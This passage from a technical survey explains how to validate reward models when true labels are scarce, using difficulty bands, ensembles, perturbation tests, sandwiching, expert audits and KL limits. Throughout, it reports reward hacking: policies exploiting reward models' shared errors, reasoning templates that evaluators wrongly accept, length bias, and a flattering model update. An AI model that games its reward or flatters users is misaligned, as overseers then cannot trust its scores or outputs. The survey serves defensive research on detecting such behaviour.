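Kordi and colleagues sorted each question set by difficulty into ten equal bands, trained a model on one band, and tested it on the other nine. Improvements were largest in neighbouring bands and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. Some models ended up worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models trained on the easiest band improved on nearby bands but deteriorated quickly from the middle of the scale onwards. The pattern was similar for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

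Part of the conflict with the earlier results comes from how difficulty was measured. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, and compared two or three broad groups. Kordi and colleagues found that these measures are poor guides to how difficult questions are for language models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with their difficulty estimates on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but −0.08 on MATH. A group of questions that is hard by school grade may therefore contain many that are easy for models, which would make transfer look better than it is.

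The negative result also has weaknesses. The smallest of the six sets has 756 questions, so each band has about 76, and an accuracy measured on one band has a margin of error of up to 11 points. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on any band made almost no difference to the others, which suggests there was little improvement to transfer. Hase and colleagues' main results also come from a 70-billion-parameter model, five times as large as the largest model behind the negative result.

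### Solving a task and evaluating a solution

Hase, Kordi, Chen and their colleagues all tested models that answer questions. A reward model judges answers written by something else. Sun and colleagues argue that judging is easier than answering, so it should transfer better from easy tasks to hard ones. Their results don't show much difference, because the models that wrote the solutions also transferred fairly well. Those models scored at most 3.2 points lower when trained only on easy problems than when trained on problems of every difficulty level.

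A reward model also has a disadvantage that a solver doesn't, because training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. If the reward model is weaker on hard tasks, more of these responses exist for those tasks. None of the three studies of solvers could have detected this problem.

Another limitation is that these experiments test whether training on easy tasks improves performance on hard ones, while a check on a reward model depends on whether its score on easy tasks predicts its score on hard ones. A reward model could gain ten points on hard tasks from training on easy ones and still order only 60% of hard pairs correctly. The averages that Hase and colleagues report are compatible with a large drop in accuracy from easy to hard questions, as long as training on hard questions would not have prevented the drop.

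### Judging safety research proposals

Research proposals are a more demanding test of evaluators, because the tasks are hard and no program can supply the labels. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well language models predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5.

The researchers' first judgements were almost useless as labels, because their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their scores in pairs and revise them. Agreement rose to 68% among revised judgements made with strong confidence. The final benchmark also requires the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals with an estimated agreement of 77%.

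Recordings of the discussions show why agreement was so low. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a discussion can fix. More careful reading wouldn't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

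The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs. All the others scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Baig and colleagues describe as at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models. It does show that strong results on checkable work don't guarantee good judgement of proposals.

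The filters also keep only the clearest cases, removing pairs that researchers were unsure about or scored only a point apart. Models would probably agree with people even less on those pairs.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different prompts. The models struggled most with the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Baig and colleagues found that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but best-of-n and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt, so a reward model would mostly make comparisons of this kind.

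Agreement with researchers is also an imperfect measure of being right. If two raters are each right with probability $p$ and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If labeling mistakes are independent, agreement of 77% corresponds to $p = 0.87$, where $p$ is the chance that a label is correct. A model that matches labels of that quality 60% of the time, with independent mistakes of its own, is right about 64% of the time. But researchers in the same field may share mistaken beliefs about which techniques will work, in which case neither figure holds. The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

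### Predicting the score on a hidden hard band

A team can test the assumption behind its own check by treating some of its labelled tasks as if they had no labels:

1. Choose a measure of difficulty that doesn't use the reward model's scores. Options include the time an expert needs, disagreement among experts, and the share of solver models that fail. These can give different orders, so it is worth using two.
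2. Sort the labelled tasks into bands. Build the comparisons in the same way in every band, with a similar mix of good and bad responses.
3. Hide the hardest band. Train a version of the reward model without it, and keep it out of every choice of settings.
4. Score the reward model on the other bands, and write down a prediction for the hidden one with a margin of error.
5. Score the hidden band and compare.
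6. Repeat the test with more bands hidden, so that the jump in difficulty is closer to the one the reward model will face in use.

Sun and colleagues' experiment follows much of this design, since the reward models had no labels above level 3, but it doesn't include a prediction made in advance. The prediction matters because almost any result on hard tasks can look reasonable afterwards.

Suppose each band has 400 independent pairs, and a reward model's accuracy in the first four is 96%, 94%, 91% and 87%. The average, 92%, is clearly too high a forecast for the fifth band. A straight line fitted to the four points falls by 3 points per band. Another option is to fit a line to the log-odds, $\log\big(a/(1-a)\big)$, where $a$ is the accuracy. This keeps every forecast between 0% and 100%, and it fits these four points almost exactly.

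| Forecast | Band 5 (hidden) | Band 8 (no labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of bands 1 to 4 | 92% | 92% |
| Straight line | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Line in log-odds | 81% (74% to 87%) | 55% (32% to 76%) |

The ranges are 95% intervals that allow for chance in the four measured scores. If the reward model scores 79% on the hidden band, plus or minus 4 points, the result fits the log-odds forecast and is a little low for the straight-line forecast. A score of 66% would fit neither. It would mean the reward model had begun to fail in a way that did not show up in the easier bands, and the team would have no basis for forecasting its score on still harder tasks.

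A reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts the result of reinforcement learning, so it shouldn't be the only measure. Running best-of-n in each difficulty band and plotting the gold reward against n shows whether overoptimisation starts earlier on harder tasks.

### What a falling trend supports

If accuracy falls from each band to the next harder one, that is good evidence that the overall average overstates accuracy on harder tasks. If accuracy on the hidden band also matches the forecast, the team has some reason to trust a forecast for tasks slightly harder than those it has labels for.

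The trend is a much weaker guide to bands far beyond the measured ones. In the example, the two lines both fit the measured bands well, but they differ by about 3 points at band 5 and 21 points at band 8. Even if the log-odds line is the right one, its interval at band 8 runs from worse than guessing to fairly good. The decline might also not be smooth. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, the true reward sometimes dropped abruptly as agents became more capable.

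A falling trend doesn't prove that the reward model is getting worse, either. Suppose it is right on 95% of pairs in every band, but the share of wrong labels rises from zero in the easiest band to 40% in the hardest, as with the physics problems. If the errors are independent, its measured accuracy falls from 95% to

$$0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.4 = 59\%$$

This is almost the same as the drop from 95% to 60% in the averaging example, with no change in the reward model. Having experts spend much longer on a sample of the hardest pairs would help tell the two explanations apart. Accuracy can also fall because good and bad responses to hard tasks are closer in quality, in which case each mistake matters less.

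A flat trend is encouraging but not conclusive, because every band in the test, including the hidden one, consists of tasks that someone managed to label. The remaining tasks may lack labels because they differ in some way other than difficulty, such as having consequences that take years to appear, and no way of splitting the labelled tasks can test for that. Those tasks need methods that don't rely on true labels.

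## Checking a reward model where no true labels exist

Without true labels, a team has to rely on indirect checks. Some compare the reward model's scores with other scores, while others use outside evidence, such as a later outcome or an expert's opinion.

### Disagreement among reward models

Disagreement between reward models can reveal errors without labels, because when two models rank a pair of responses in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong. A team can score the same responses with an ensemble of separately trained reward models and treat a wide spread in the scores as a warning. It can also make the reward more cautious by using the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for variance.

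*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested both cautious rules in 2023. The main experiment used five reward models of 44 million parameters that differed only in their random seeds. A gold model supplied the preferences, and one version of the experiment flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, best-of-n reached a final gold score up to about 30% higher with an ensemble than with a single model, or about 75% with the noisy labels. Both cautious rules avoided overoptimisation, but a plain average didn't when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the cautious rules also needed a KL penalty. A weight of 0.01 was enough for them, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which reduced performance.

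Those conditions suited ensembles because the wrong labels were random and the gold model's preferences counted as the truth, so there was no human rater bias for all five models to learn.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and got a more mixed result. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to produce 25 reward models. These were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but two models with different pretraining chose a different best-of-16 response more than half the time. On a summarisation task, responses chosen by an ensemble with varied pretraining beat the original policy's responses 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single model.

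Some errors remained because every member of the ensemble shared them. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of the answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, the policy wrote about half of its answers as lists. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded summary quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy.

### Five models that agree on the wrong answer

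Suppose raters tend to favour confident answers, and five reward models learn from their ratings. A medical question has two responses, one cautious and correct, the other confident and wrong.

| Response | True score | Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, correct | 7 | 7.1, 6.9, 7.0, 7.2, 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.02 |
| Confident, wrong | 4 | 9.1, 8.8, 9.0, 9.2, 8.9 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.02 |

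The wrong response scores 2 points higher on the mean, the lowest score and the variance-penalised score. Adding a sixth model with a new seed wouldn't help, because it would be trained on the same ratings.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the general relationship. Let each of $J$ models have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two models' errors, and suppose any constant offset on a prompt is the same for all of them. Then

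$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

where disagreement is the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. The table uses five models and an error variance of 1. The last column is the number of independent models that would give an equally reliable mean, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$.

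| Correlation of errors | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |

The ensemble with less disagreement is less reliable. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the scores alone can detect the error the models share. In the medical example, the five models would give the same scores if the confident response actually deserved a 9. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that an ensemble of $n$ unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable result at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, but that shared mistakes remain.

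Training the ensemble members on labels from different groups of raters should reveal more than changing the seed. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 points but reversed its preference on 11% of pairs. Some of those reversals may be ordinary variation between training runs, but comparing the two models' preferences would still have revealed disagreement that their accuracy scores didn't show.

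Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes, so combining them is a limited safeguard. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine general language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of the items are ambiguous, but even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. On preference pairs from RewardBench, they were equivalent to 2.0. In each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies.

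Optimising against several evaluators makes the errors they share worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports training a policy this way on school maths problems. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the combined reward kept rising, because the policy had learned templates of bad reasoning that most evaluators accepted.

### Rewording a response or inserting an error

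Even when nobody knows what score a response deserves, we can still know how a change to the response should affect its score. Rewording it without changing the content shouldn't affect how it ranks against other responses, and adding a mistake should lower its score.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the original RewardBench in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typos and renamed variables in code. In the benchmark's maths pairs, the correct solution always had its answer in a box and the wrong one always had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case, so the reward model had partly been recognising the box. They then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On difficult chat pairs, this reduced the average accuracy loss across all the changes from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but accuracy on the unaltered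 pairs also fell, from 70.6% to 66.4%.

A change can weaken a preference without reversing it. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, therefore measured how far the Bradley-Terry probability of the better response fell after each of ten changes. To rule out chance, they randomly flipped the signs of the individual falls many times and checked how often the result looked as bad as the real one. They tested 26 reward models on chat. Translating the responses significantly weakened the preferences of 22 of them. According to the published table, 15 of those 22 also failed on at least one trivial change to the prompt, such as a typo or a stray web link. (The paper's text says that 21 failed on both kinds of change.)

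Zang and colleagues also trained policies with ten of the reward models, five that had done well on the test and five that had done badly. Each reward model trained one policy on ordinary data and another on altered prompts and responses. The worse the reward model's test result, the more often the second policy lost to the first (Spearman −0.88). This is good evidence that the test predicts sensitivity to such changes, but it doesn't show which reward model trains the best policy, because each policy competed only against one trained with the same reward model. Choosing five good and five bad models also makes the correlation look stronger than it would across a typical set.

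A reward model that gives every response the same score would pass all of these rewording tests. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) similarly notes that robot reward models can be stable under paraphrase and still be systematically wrong. The tests can also reject a good model if the change affects quality, for example when expanding a weak answer adds a useful detail.

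Inserted errors test the opposite requirement. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,203 answer pairs, about two thirds of them on law, policy and compliance. For those, two attorneys wrote or revised sound answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one with a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. Law students then checked the pairs. Eight reward models preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, but these averages hid large differences between types of flaw. GRM-Llama-3.2 chose correctly every time in one category of broken reasoning, but only 21.4% of the time when the flawed answer left out proper caveats. Training a policy on that reward would probably teach it to drop caveats.

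Inserting an error in one step may require changing later steps too. Suppose a solution calculates 12 × 4 = 48 and then adds 10 to get 58. If a tester changes only the 48 to 46, the next line no longer follows, and a reward model could detect the mismatch without checking the multiplication. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by starting from a verified chain of reasoning, making one step invalid, and recomputing everything after it. In this example, the altered solution would end in 56 and be consistent apart from the false multiplication.

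The two kinds of test can give opposite results. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) examined reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. Rewording changed the scores of two such models by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. But when the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, one model's score typically fell by about 0.8, while the other's barely changed. Testing only rewording would not have revealed the second model's failure. Policies trained on this type of reward reached scores above 0.9 on competition problems while getting fewer than 4% of the answers right.

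### Sandwiching

Expert judgement will eventually be insufficient too. Yang and colleagues note that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors as tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty. Sandwiching simulates that situation on tasks where experts still know the answer. The name comes from the AI system's ability, which lies between that of the non-experts who do the judging and that of the experts who check them.

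1. Choose tasks that non-experts can't judge reliably but experts can.
2. Have the experts record their answers, and keep these hidden.
3. Let non-experts judge with AI help, such as asking a model to explain a response or look for mistakes in it.
4. Compare their judgements with the experts' answers, and with the results for non-experts alone and the AI alone.

Suppose there are 400 pairs of responses. Non-experts alone choose correctly on 60%, the AI alone on 75%, and non-experts with AI help on 82%. The most informative pairs are the 100 that the AI gets wrong. If people copied the AI, they would get none of these right. If they get 43 right, along with 285 of the other 300, they are catching a good part of the AI's mistakes and adding few of their own.

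The team can then score the reward model against both sets of judgements. If it agrees with the assisted non-experts on 80% of pairs and with the experts on 78%, assisted judgements look like a usable substitute for expert labels on similar tasks. If the figures are 90% and 70%, the reward model and the assisted judges probably share errors. Shared errors are most likely when the assistant and the reward model come from the same base model.

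A good result supports the judging method more directly than it supports the reward model, and using the method on harder tasks still requires extrapolating. An assistant that explains legal questions honestly and well may be much more misleading about a research proposal that no expert can assess. Giving every judge the same assistant could also make their mistakes more alike. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the nine language models, and human judges might lose some of that advantage if they are assisted.

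### Waiting for the outcome

Some tasks have no answer yet but will have one later. A team can record the reward model's score for a research proposal or forecast now, along with the model's version, and compare the score with the outcome when it arrives. The correct answer can't have leaked into the training data, because it didn't exist when the model was trained.

The main difficulty is that some cases never resolve, and those that do aren't typical. If the chance of resolution depends on something the team can observe, weighting corrects for it:

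$$\text{estimated success rate} = \frac{\sum_{i} y_i/p_i}{\sum_{i} 1/p_i}$$

The sums cover only resolved cases, where $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $p_i$ is the chance that a case of that kind resolves in time. If 80% of short projects and 20% of long ones finish within a year, each finished long project counts four times as much as a finished short one.

Weighting doesn't help when the outcome itself affects whether anyone reports it. Suppose a reward model gave high scores to 200 proposals. A year later, 100 have reported results, and 64 of those succeeded. The success rate is 64% among the reported projects, but for all 200 it could be anywhere from 32%, if none of the others succeeded, to 82%, if they all did. To narrow this range, the team picks 25 of the unreported projects at random and finds out what happened to each. If four succeeded, the estimated success rate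 is 16% for the unreported projects and 40% for all 200, give or take about 7 points for the overall figure.

A 40% success rate among high-scoring proposals is hard to interpret without the rate among low-scoring ones. If the two rates are the same, the score doesn't predict success. People rarely carry out proposals that scored badly, so the team has to arrange for a few of them, chosen at random, to go ahead. The results also come from proposals the policy made a year ago, before any further training.

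### Auditing the highest scores

Expert labels are slow to collect, so an audit should sample most heavily from the high-scoring outputs that training favours. It can still estimate the error rate for all $N$ outputs by dividing each audited error by its chance of selection:

$$\text{estimated error rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{audited}} \frac{e_i}{p_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 if the expert finds that the reward model seriously overrated output $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that the audit included it.

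Suppose a policy writes 100,000 outputs. The reward model seriously overrates 20% of the top-scoring 1,000 and 2% of the rest. An expert has time to check 500 outputs.

| Audit | Top-scoring outputs checked | Estimate for the top 1% | Estimate for all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | about 5 | almost no information | 2.2% ± 1.3 |
| 250 from the top 1%, 250 from the rest | 250 | 20% ± 5 | 2.2% ± 1.7 |

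The second audit is slightly less precise overall, but it finds the problem that would affect best-of-100. Sampling instead where the models in an ensemble disagree would miss errors that they all share. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples for labelling that way did no better than choosing at random.

The expert shouldn't see the reward model's scores, which could influence the verdict. Adding a few outputs with inserted errors shows how many mistakes the expert misses. At least two experts should grade the same outputs, because with only one, the expert's mistakes can't be told apart from the reward model's. If the reward model's errors and the expert's each have a variance of 1, comparing the two suggests that the reward model's error variance is 2. Afrin and Shihab remove the excess by measuring the reward model's error against each expert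 separately and taking the covariance of the two measurements, which gives 1 if the experts err independently of each other and of the reward model.

Experts trained in the same field may not err independently, and the method needs a lot of data. When Afrin and Shihab tried to turn it into a guarantee on real maths problems, 80 pairs of responses gave a bound too loose to use, and a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. A few hundred expert judgements can reveal a frequent error among the top scores, but they can't rule out a rare one.

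### Which checks can support a reward model

Ensembles and rewording tests can reject a reward model but can't validate it, because models that learned the same bias agree with one another, and a model that ignores quality altogether is unaffected by rewording. Tests with inserted errors are slightly more informative. Passing one is evidence that the reward model detects that kind of mistake in responses like those tested, but not that it detects other kinds.

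Delayed outcomes and expert audits can support a reward model because they don't rely on its own scores or on similar models. Outcomes are stronger evidence than audits when they measure what the designers want, since experts can share the raters' biases. Sandwiching can support using assisted judgements as labels, but it supports the reward model only through those labels. If a task has no later outcome to measure and experts can't judge the work even with help, none of these checks can show that a high score means high quality.

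## Deciding whether to use the reward model and how hard to optimise it

The checks often give mixed results. A reward model can rank easy answers well but hard ones poorly, and optimising against it can improve a policy for a while before damaging it. The team then has to decide which uses the evidence supports, because a single pass or fail would either allow too many uses or discard a useful model.

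### An invented case

The numbers in this case are made up. A team has a reward model that grades long technical answers. To check it, they have 400 labelled pairs of answers to easy questions, 60 expert-labelled pairs of answers to hard questions, and a stronger language model that serves as the gold judge.

| Check | Result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model on easy pairs | 352 of 400 right (88%) | 85% to 91% |
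| Reward model on hard pairs | 41 of 60 right (68%) | 57% to 80% |
| Gold judge on hard pairs | 50 of 60 right (83%) | 74% to 93% |

The reward model is better than guessing on hard pairs, but 60 pairs are too few to show by how much. The gold judge makes 10 mistakes, 7 of them on pairs that the reward model also gets wrong. If their mistakes were independent, only about 3 would overlap. Because the gold judge misses 7 of the reward model's 19 errors, gold scores will probably make the reward model look better than it is.

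Few published studies check their gold judge this closely. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, the judges agreed with two human annotators on 88% of labels, and the annotators agreed with each other on 93%. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average gap of 0.095 between judge and human scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but this average doesn't show whether the judge errs in one direction. Xie and colleagues audited 100 responses and found 90.9% agreement with GPT-4o's labels. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity, which a policy can imitate.

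The team then runs best-of-n on 200 easy and 200 hard questions. Gains are measured in standard deviations of the starting policy's scores, and each gold figure has a margin of error of about 0.14.

| $n$ | KL | Gain in learned reward | Gold gain, easy | Gold gain, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 1.07 | 0.39 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.83 | 1.10 | 0.24 |

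The gold score levels off on easy questions, but on hard ones it peaks at around 16 responses and has lost half its gain by 256.

### Permitted uses

The team's verdict is a list of permitted uses:

| Use | Evidence it needs | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Accuracy on the kind of answers in the dataset, plus an expert audit of the answers kept | Yes, keeping the better half of the answers to each question |
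| Light best-of-n | A gold curve that extends well past the planned $n$, on easy and hard questions | Yes, up to $n = 5$ |
| Long reinforcement learning | Trial runs against the frozen reward with several seeds, and a gold measure that doesn't share its errors | Not yet |

Filtering and best-of-n only select among existing answers, so they need less evidence than reinforcement learning, which can build up new behaviour. But filtering can still optimise hard if it keeps only a small share of the answers. Keeping the top share $f$ of the answers to each question gives a KL divergence of $\log(1/f)$, which is 0.69 for the top half and 2.3 for the top tenth. The latter is more than for best-of-16.

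A team can also restrict which prompts it uses when optimising against the reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, describes leaving instruction-following and agent tasks out of its learned-reward stage because the reward model couldn't reliably judge complex constraints. It also describes rejecting a more varied set of prompts after a trial in which the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning got worse.

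### Setting the limit

The limit on optimisation should come from the worst band that the reward model will face, which here is the hard questions. The measured peak is at $n = 16$, but its position is uncertain, and errors that the gold judge shares with the reward model may have made it appear at too high an $n$. The team therefore limits the KL divergence to 0.92, half its value of 1.84 at the peak, and uses best-of-5, which has a divergence of 0.81.

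Such a margin costs little because the curve is flat near its top. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $d^*$ is its value at the peak, the share of the peak gain at $d$ is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{d}{d^*}\right)^2$$

At half the divergence, $d/d^*$ is 0.71 and the share is 91%. Best-of-5 misses more of the available gain on easy questions, so the team could allow a larger $n$ there if it can sort questions by difficulty without using the reward model.

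This limit doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, where KL divergence grows at a different rate. A limit from one policy also may not suit another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that workable KL budgets differ between model sizes. For a long run, the team needs trial runs with the same policy and several seeds, and should set the limit from the seed whose gold score peaks earliest.

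### The cost of a wrong decision

Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model is bad for a particular use, $C_A$ the cost of accepting a bad one, and $C_R$ the cost of rejecting a good one. If those are the only two choices, accepting is cheaper on average when

$$p < \frac{C_R}{C_A + C_R}$$

Suppose a long run on a bad reward would cost \$500,000 in computing, repairs and harm to users, while rejecting a good reward would cost \$100,000 in delay. The team should accept the reward only if $p$, the probability that it is bad, is below 17%. The team guesses 30% from the hard-question results, so it should reject the reward.

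A third choice is to spend \$20,000 on trial runs and more expert labels. Suppose this would catch 80% of bad reward models and wrongly reject 10% of good ones.

| Choice | Calculation (thousands of dollars) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start the long run | 0.3 × 500 | \$150,000 |
| Reject the reward model | 0.7 × 100 | \$70,000 |
| Test further, then decide | 20 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 500 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 | \$57,000 |

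The 30% is only a judgement, but testing further is the cheapest choice for any value of $p$ between about 7% and 37%. Accepting the reward model is less risky for best-of-5 because the team can switch it off within minutes. If accepting a bad reward for best-of-5 would cost \$20,000, rejecting a good one would cost \$50,000, and $p$ is 5%, then the expected cost of accepting is \$1,000, compared with \$47,500 for rejecting.

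The harm from accepting a bad reward is easy to underestimate. Before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call". It rolled the update back within days, but some effects of a bad reward last longer than the reward itself. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it traced the goblin habit to the "Nerdy" reward, and it found many examples of the creature words in that model's fine-tuning data.

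### What to watch during training

The most important measurement is the gold score on a fixed set of held-out prompts, taken on a schedule that the team sets beforehand. In the rubric experiments by Yang and colleagues, the gold judge scored the policy every 20 steps, or 30 times in a 600-step run. With that many checks, an occasional low score is likely by chance. A reasonable rule is to stop when two checks in a row fall below the best score by more than the margin of error. The team then returns to the best checkpoint and scores it on new prompts, since the highest of 30 noisy scores is probably too high.

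The training reward can't replace this measurement. On science questions, Yang and colleagues compared runs that kept all the criteria with runs that dropped half of them. Late in training, the average training rewards were 94.8% and 95.7% respectively, but the gold scores were seven points apart.

Rewards near the maximum are a warning sign, especially when GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. According to *Rufus-Air*, when one response in a group of 16 scores higher than the rest, it gets the same boost of 3.75 whether it leads by 1.0 or by 0.1. In the developers' paired trials on web-search tasks with a noisy judge, the policy trained without the division scored higher on held-out questions at every matched check (55.8 to 64.8, against 49.7 to 58.7 with it).

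The team should also watch for behaviour outside the range it tested, including KL divergence above the limit, rewards higher than any in the stress test, and changes in length or style. Length is easy to track and often the first to change. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), average response length under a frozen reward rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the human demonstrations averaged 532. Yang and colleagues also found that the policy's wording became less varied in the runs where gold scores fell most.

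### When to relabel and test again

Any of these warnings, or a change in the policy, the prompts or the reward model, is a reason to pause and collect new labels. The new labels should be for responses from the current policy, which may no longer behave as it did when the old ones were collected. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, Dandapanthula and colleagues found that recalibrating the judge on their envelope samples mitigated reward hacking, while recalibrating it on responses from the original model did not.

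Some developers update the reward while training continues. In the inverse reinforcement learning experiment, refitting the reward to the policy's new responses suppressed the growth in response length. *CARE* (2026) recommends rewriting rubrics as new loopholes appear, because fresh human feedback is slow and expensive. But earlier test results don't describe the updated reward, so developers need to repeat at least the quick checks after each update.

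Correcting a bias overall can also make it worse in particular settings or reverse its direction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines a correction meant to stop reward models from favouring long answers. The correction cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 over a whole set of chat prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, three of the four reward models had a stronger length bias than before, now in favour of short answers. On maths problems, all four favoured long answers more strongly than before. A team that repeated only the overall test would have thought the problem solved, but the remaining bias would still affect best-of-n and GRPO.

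### Why a test set wears out

When a team uses a test set to choose between reward models, it also selects for luck. Suppose the team in the invented case tries 20 versions that all have a true accuracy of 68% on hard pairs. With 60 pairs, chance gives each score a standard deviation of 6 points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of them will score about 79% on average, which looks like an 11-point improvement.

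Larger test sets help. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the size needed to measure $T$ models to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ that every estimate is that close:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of 5 points and $\delta = 0.05$, testing one model takes 738 pairs and testing 20 models takes 1,337. The formula assumes that the team chose all 20 models before seeing any results. The guarantee fails if each version depends on how the last one scored. Collecting a new test set of 1,337 pairs for each version restores the guarantee, but takes about 26,700 pairs in total.

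According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the error is of order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for $k$ models chosen in advance, but can reach $\sqrt{k/n}$ for models chosen in response to earlier scores. Going from 25 models to 100 raises the first by about 20% and doubles the second. Real projects usually do better than this worst case because successive versions make many of the same mistakes, so chance has less effect on how their scores compare.

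*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a way to reuse a test set safely. The algorithm compares each model's score on the training data with its score on the test set, and returns a noisy version of the test score only when the two differ noticeably. This method needs far more than 60 pairs. A small team can instead leave its hard pairs unused until it has chosen a final version, test on them once, then move them to the development set and label new ones.

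### What developers have disclosed

Developers published little in 2025 and 2026 about how accurate their own reward models are. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese reasoning model, is unusually specific about how the company checked its reward model, but gives no scores. The company tested the reward model on a human-labelled benchmark and compared its best-of-$n$ picks with the best of the $n$ answers. The report says offline testing and prevention "frequently failed" to stop length bias during training, so the company monitored length throughout and recalibrated the reward model whenever the policy began to exploit that bias.

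*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. The paper gives the size of the two reward models' training sets (66,000 preference pairs for helpfulness and 106,000 labelled prompts for safety) but not their held-out accuracy. The developers of Rufus-Air also put their learned-reward stage last and released the checkpoint from iteration 29. Every five steps they scored responses to outside prompts, but they used the same reward model that they were training against, so the check couldn't reveal that model's errors. Separate benchmarks did improve. For example, the creative-writing win rate rose from 38.6% to 53.0%.

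American companies have disclosed more about failures than about validation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reviews reward hacking in training, but its description of the training process doesn't mention a reward model or its validation. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, acknowledges errors in the company's training, monitoring and evaluation processes. Anthropic judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk at that model's level of capability, but that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

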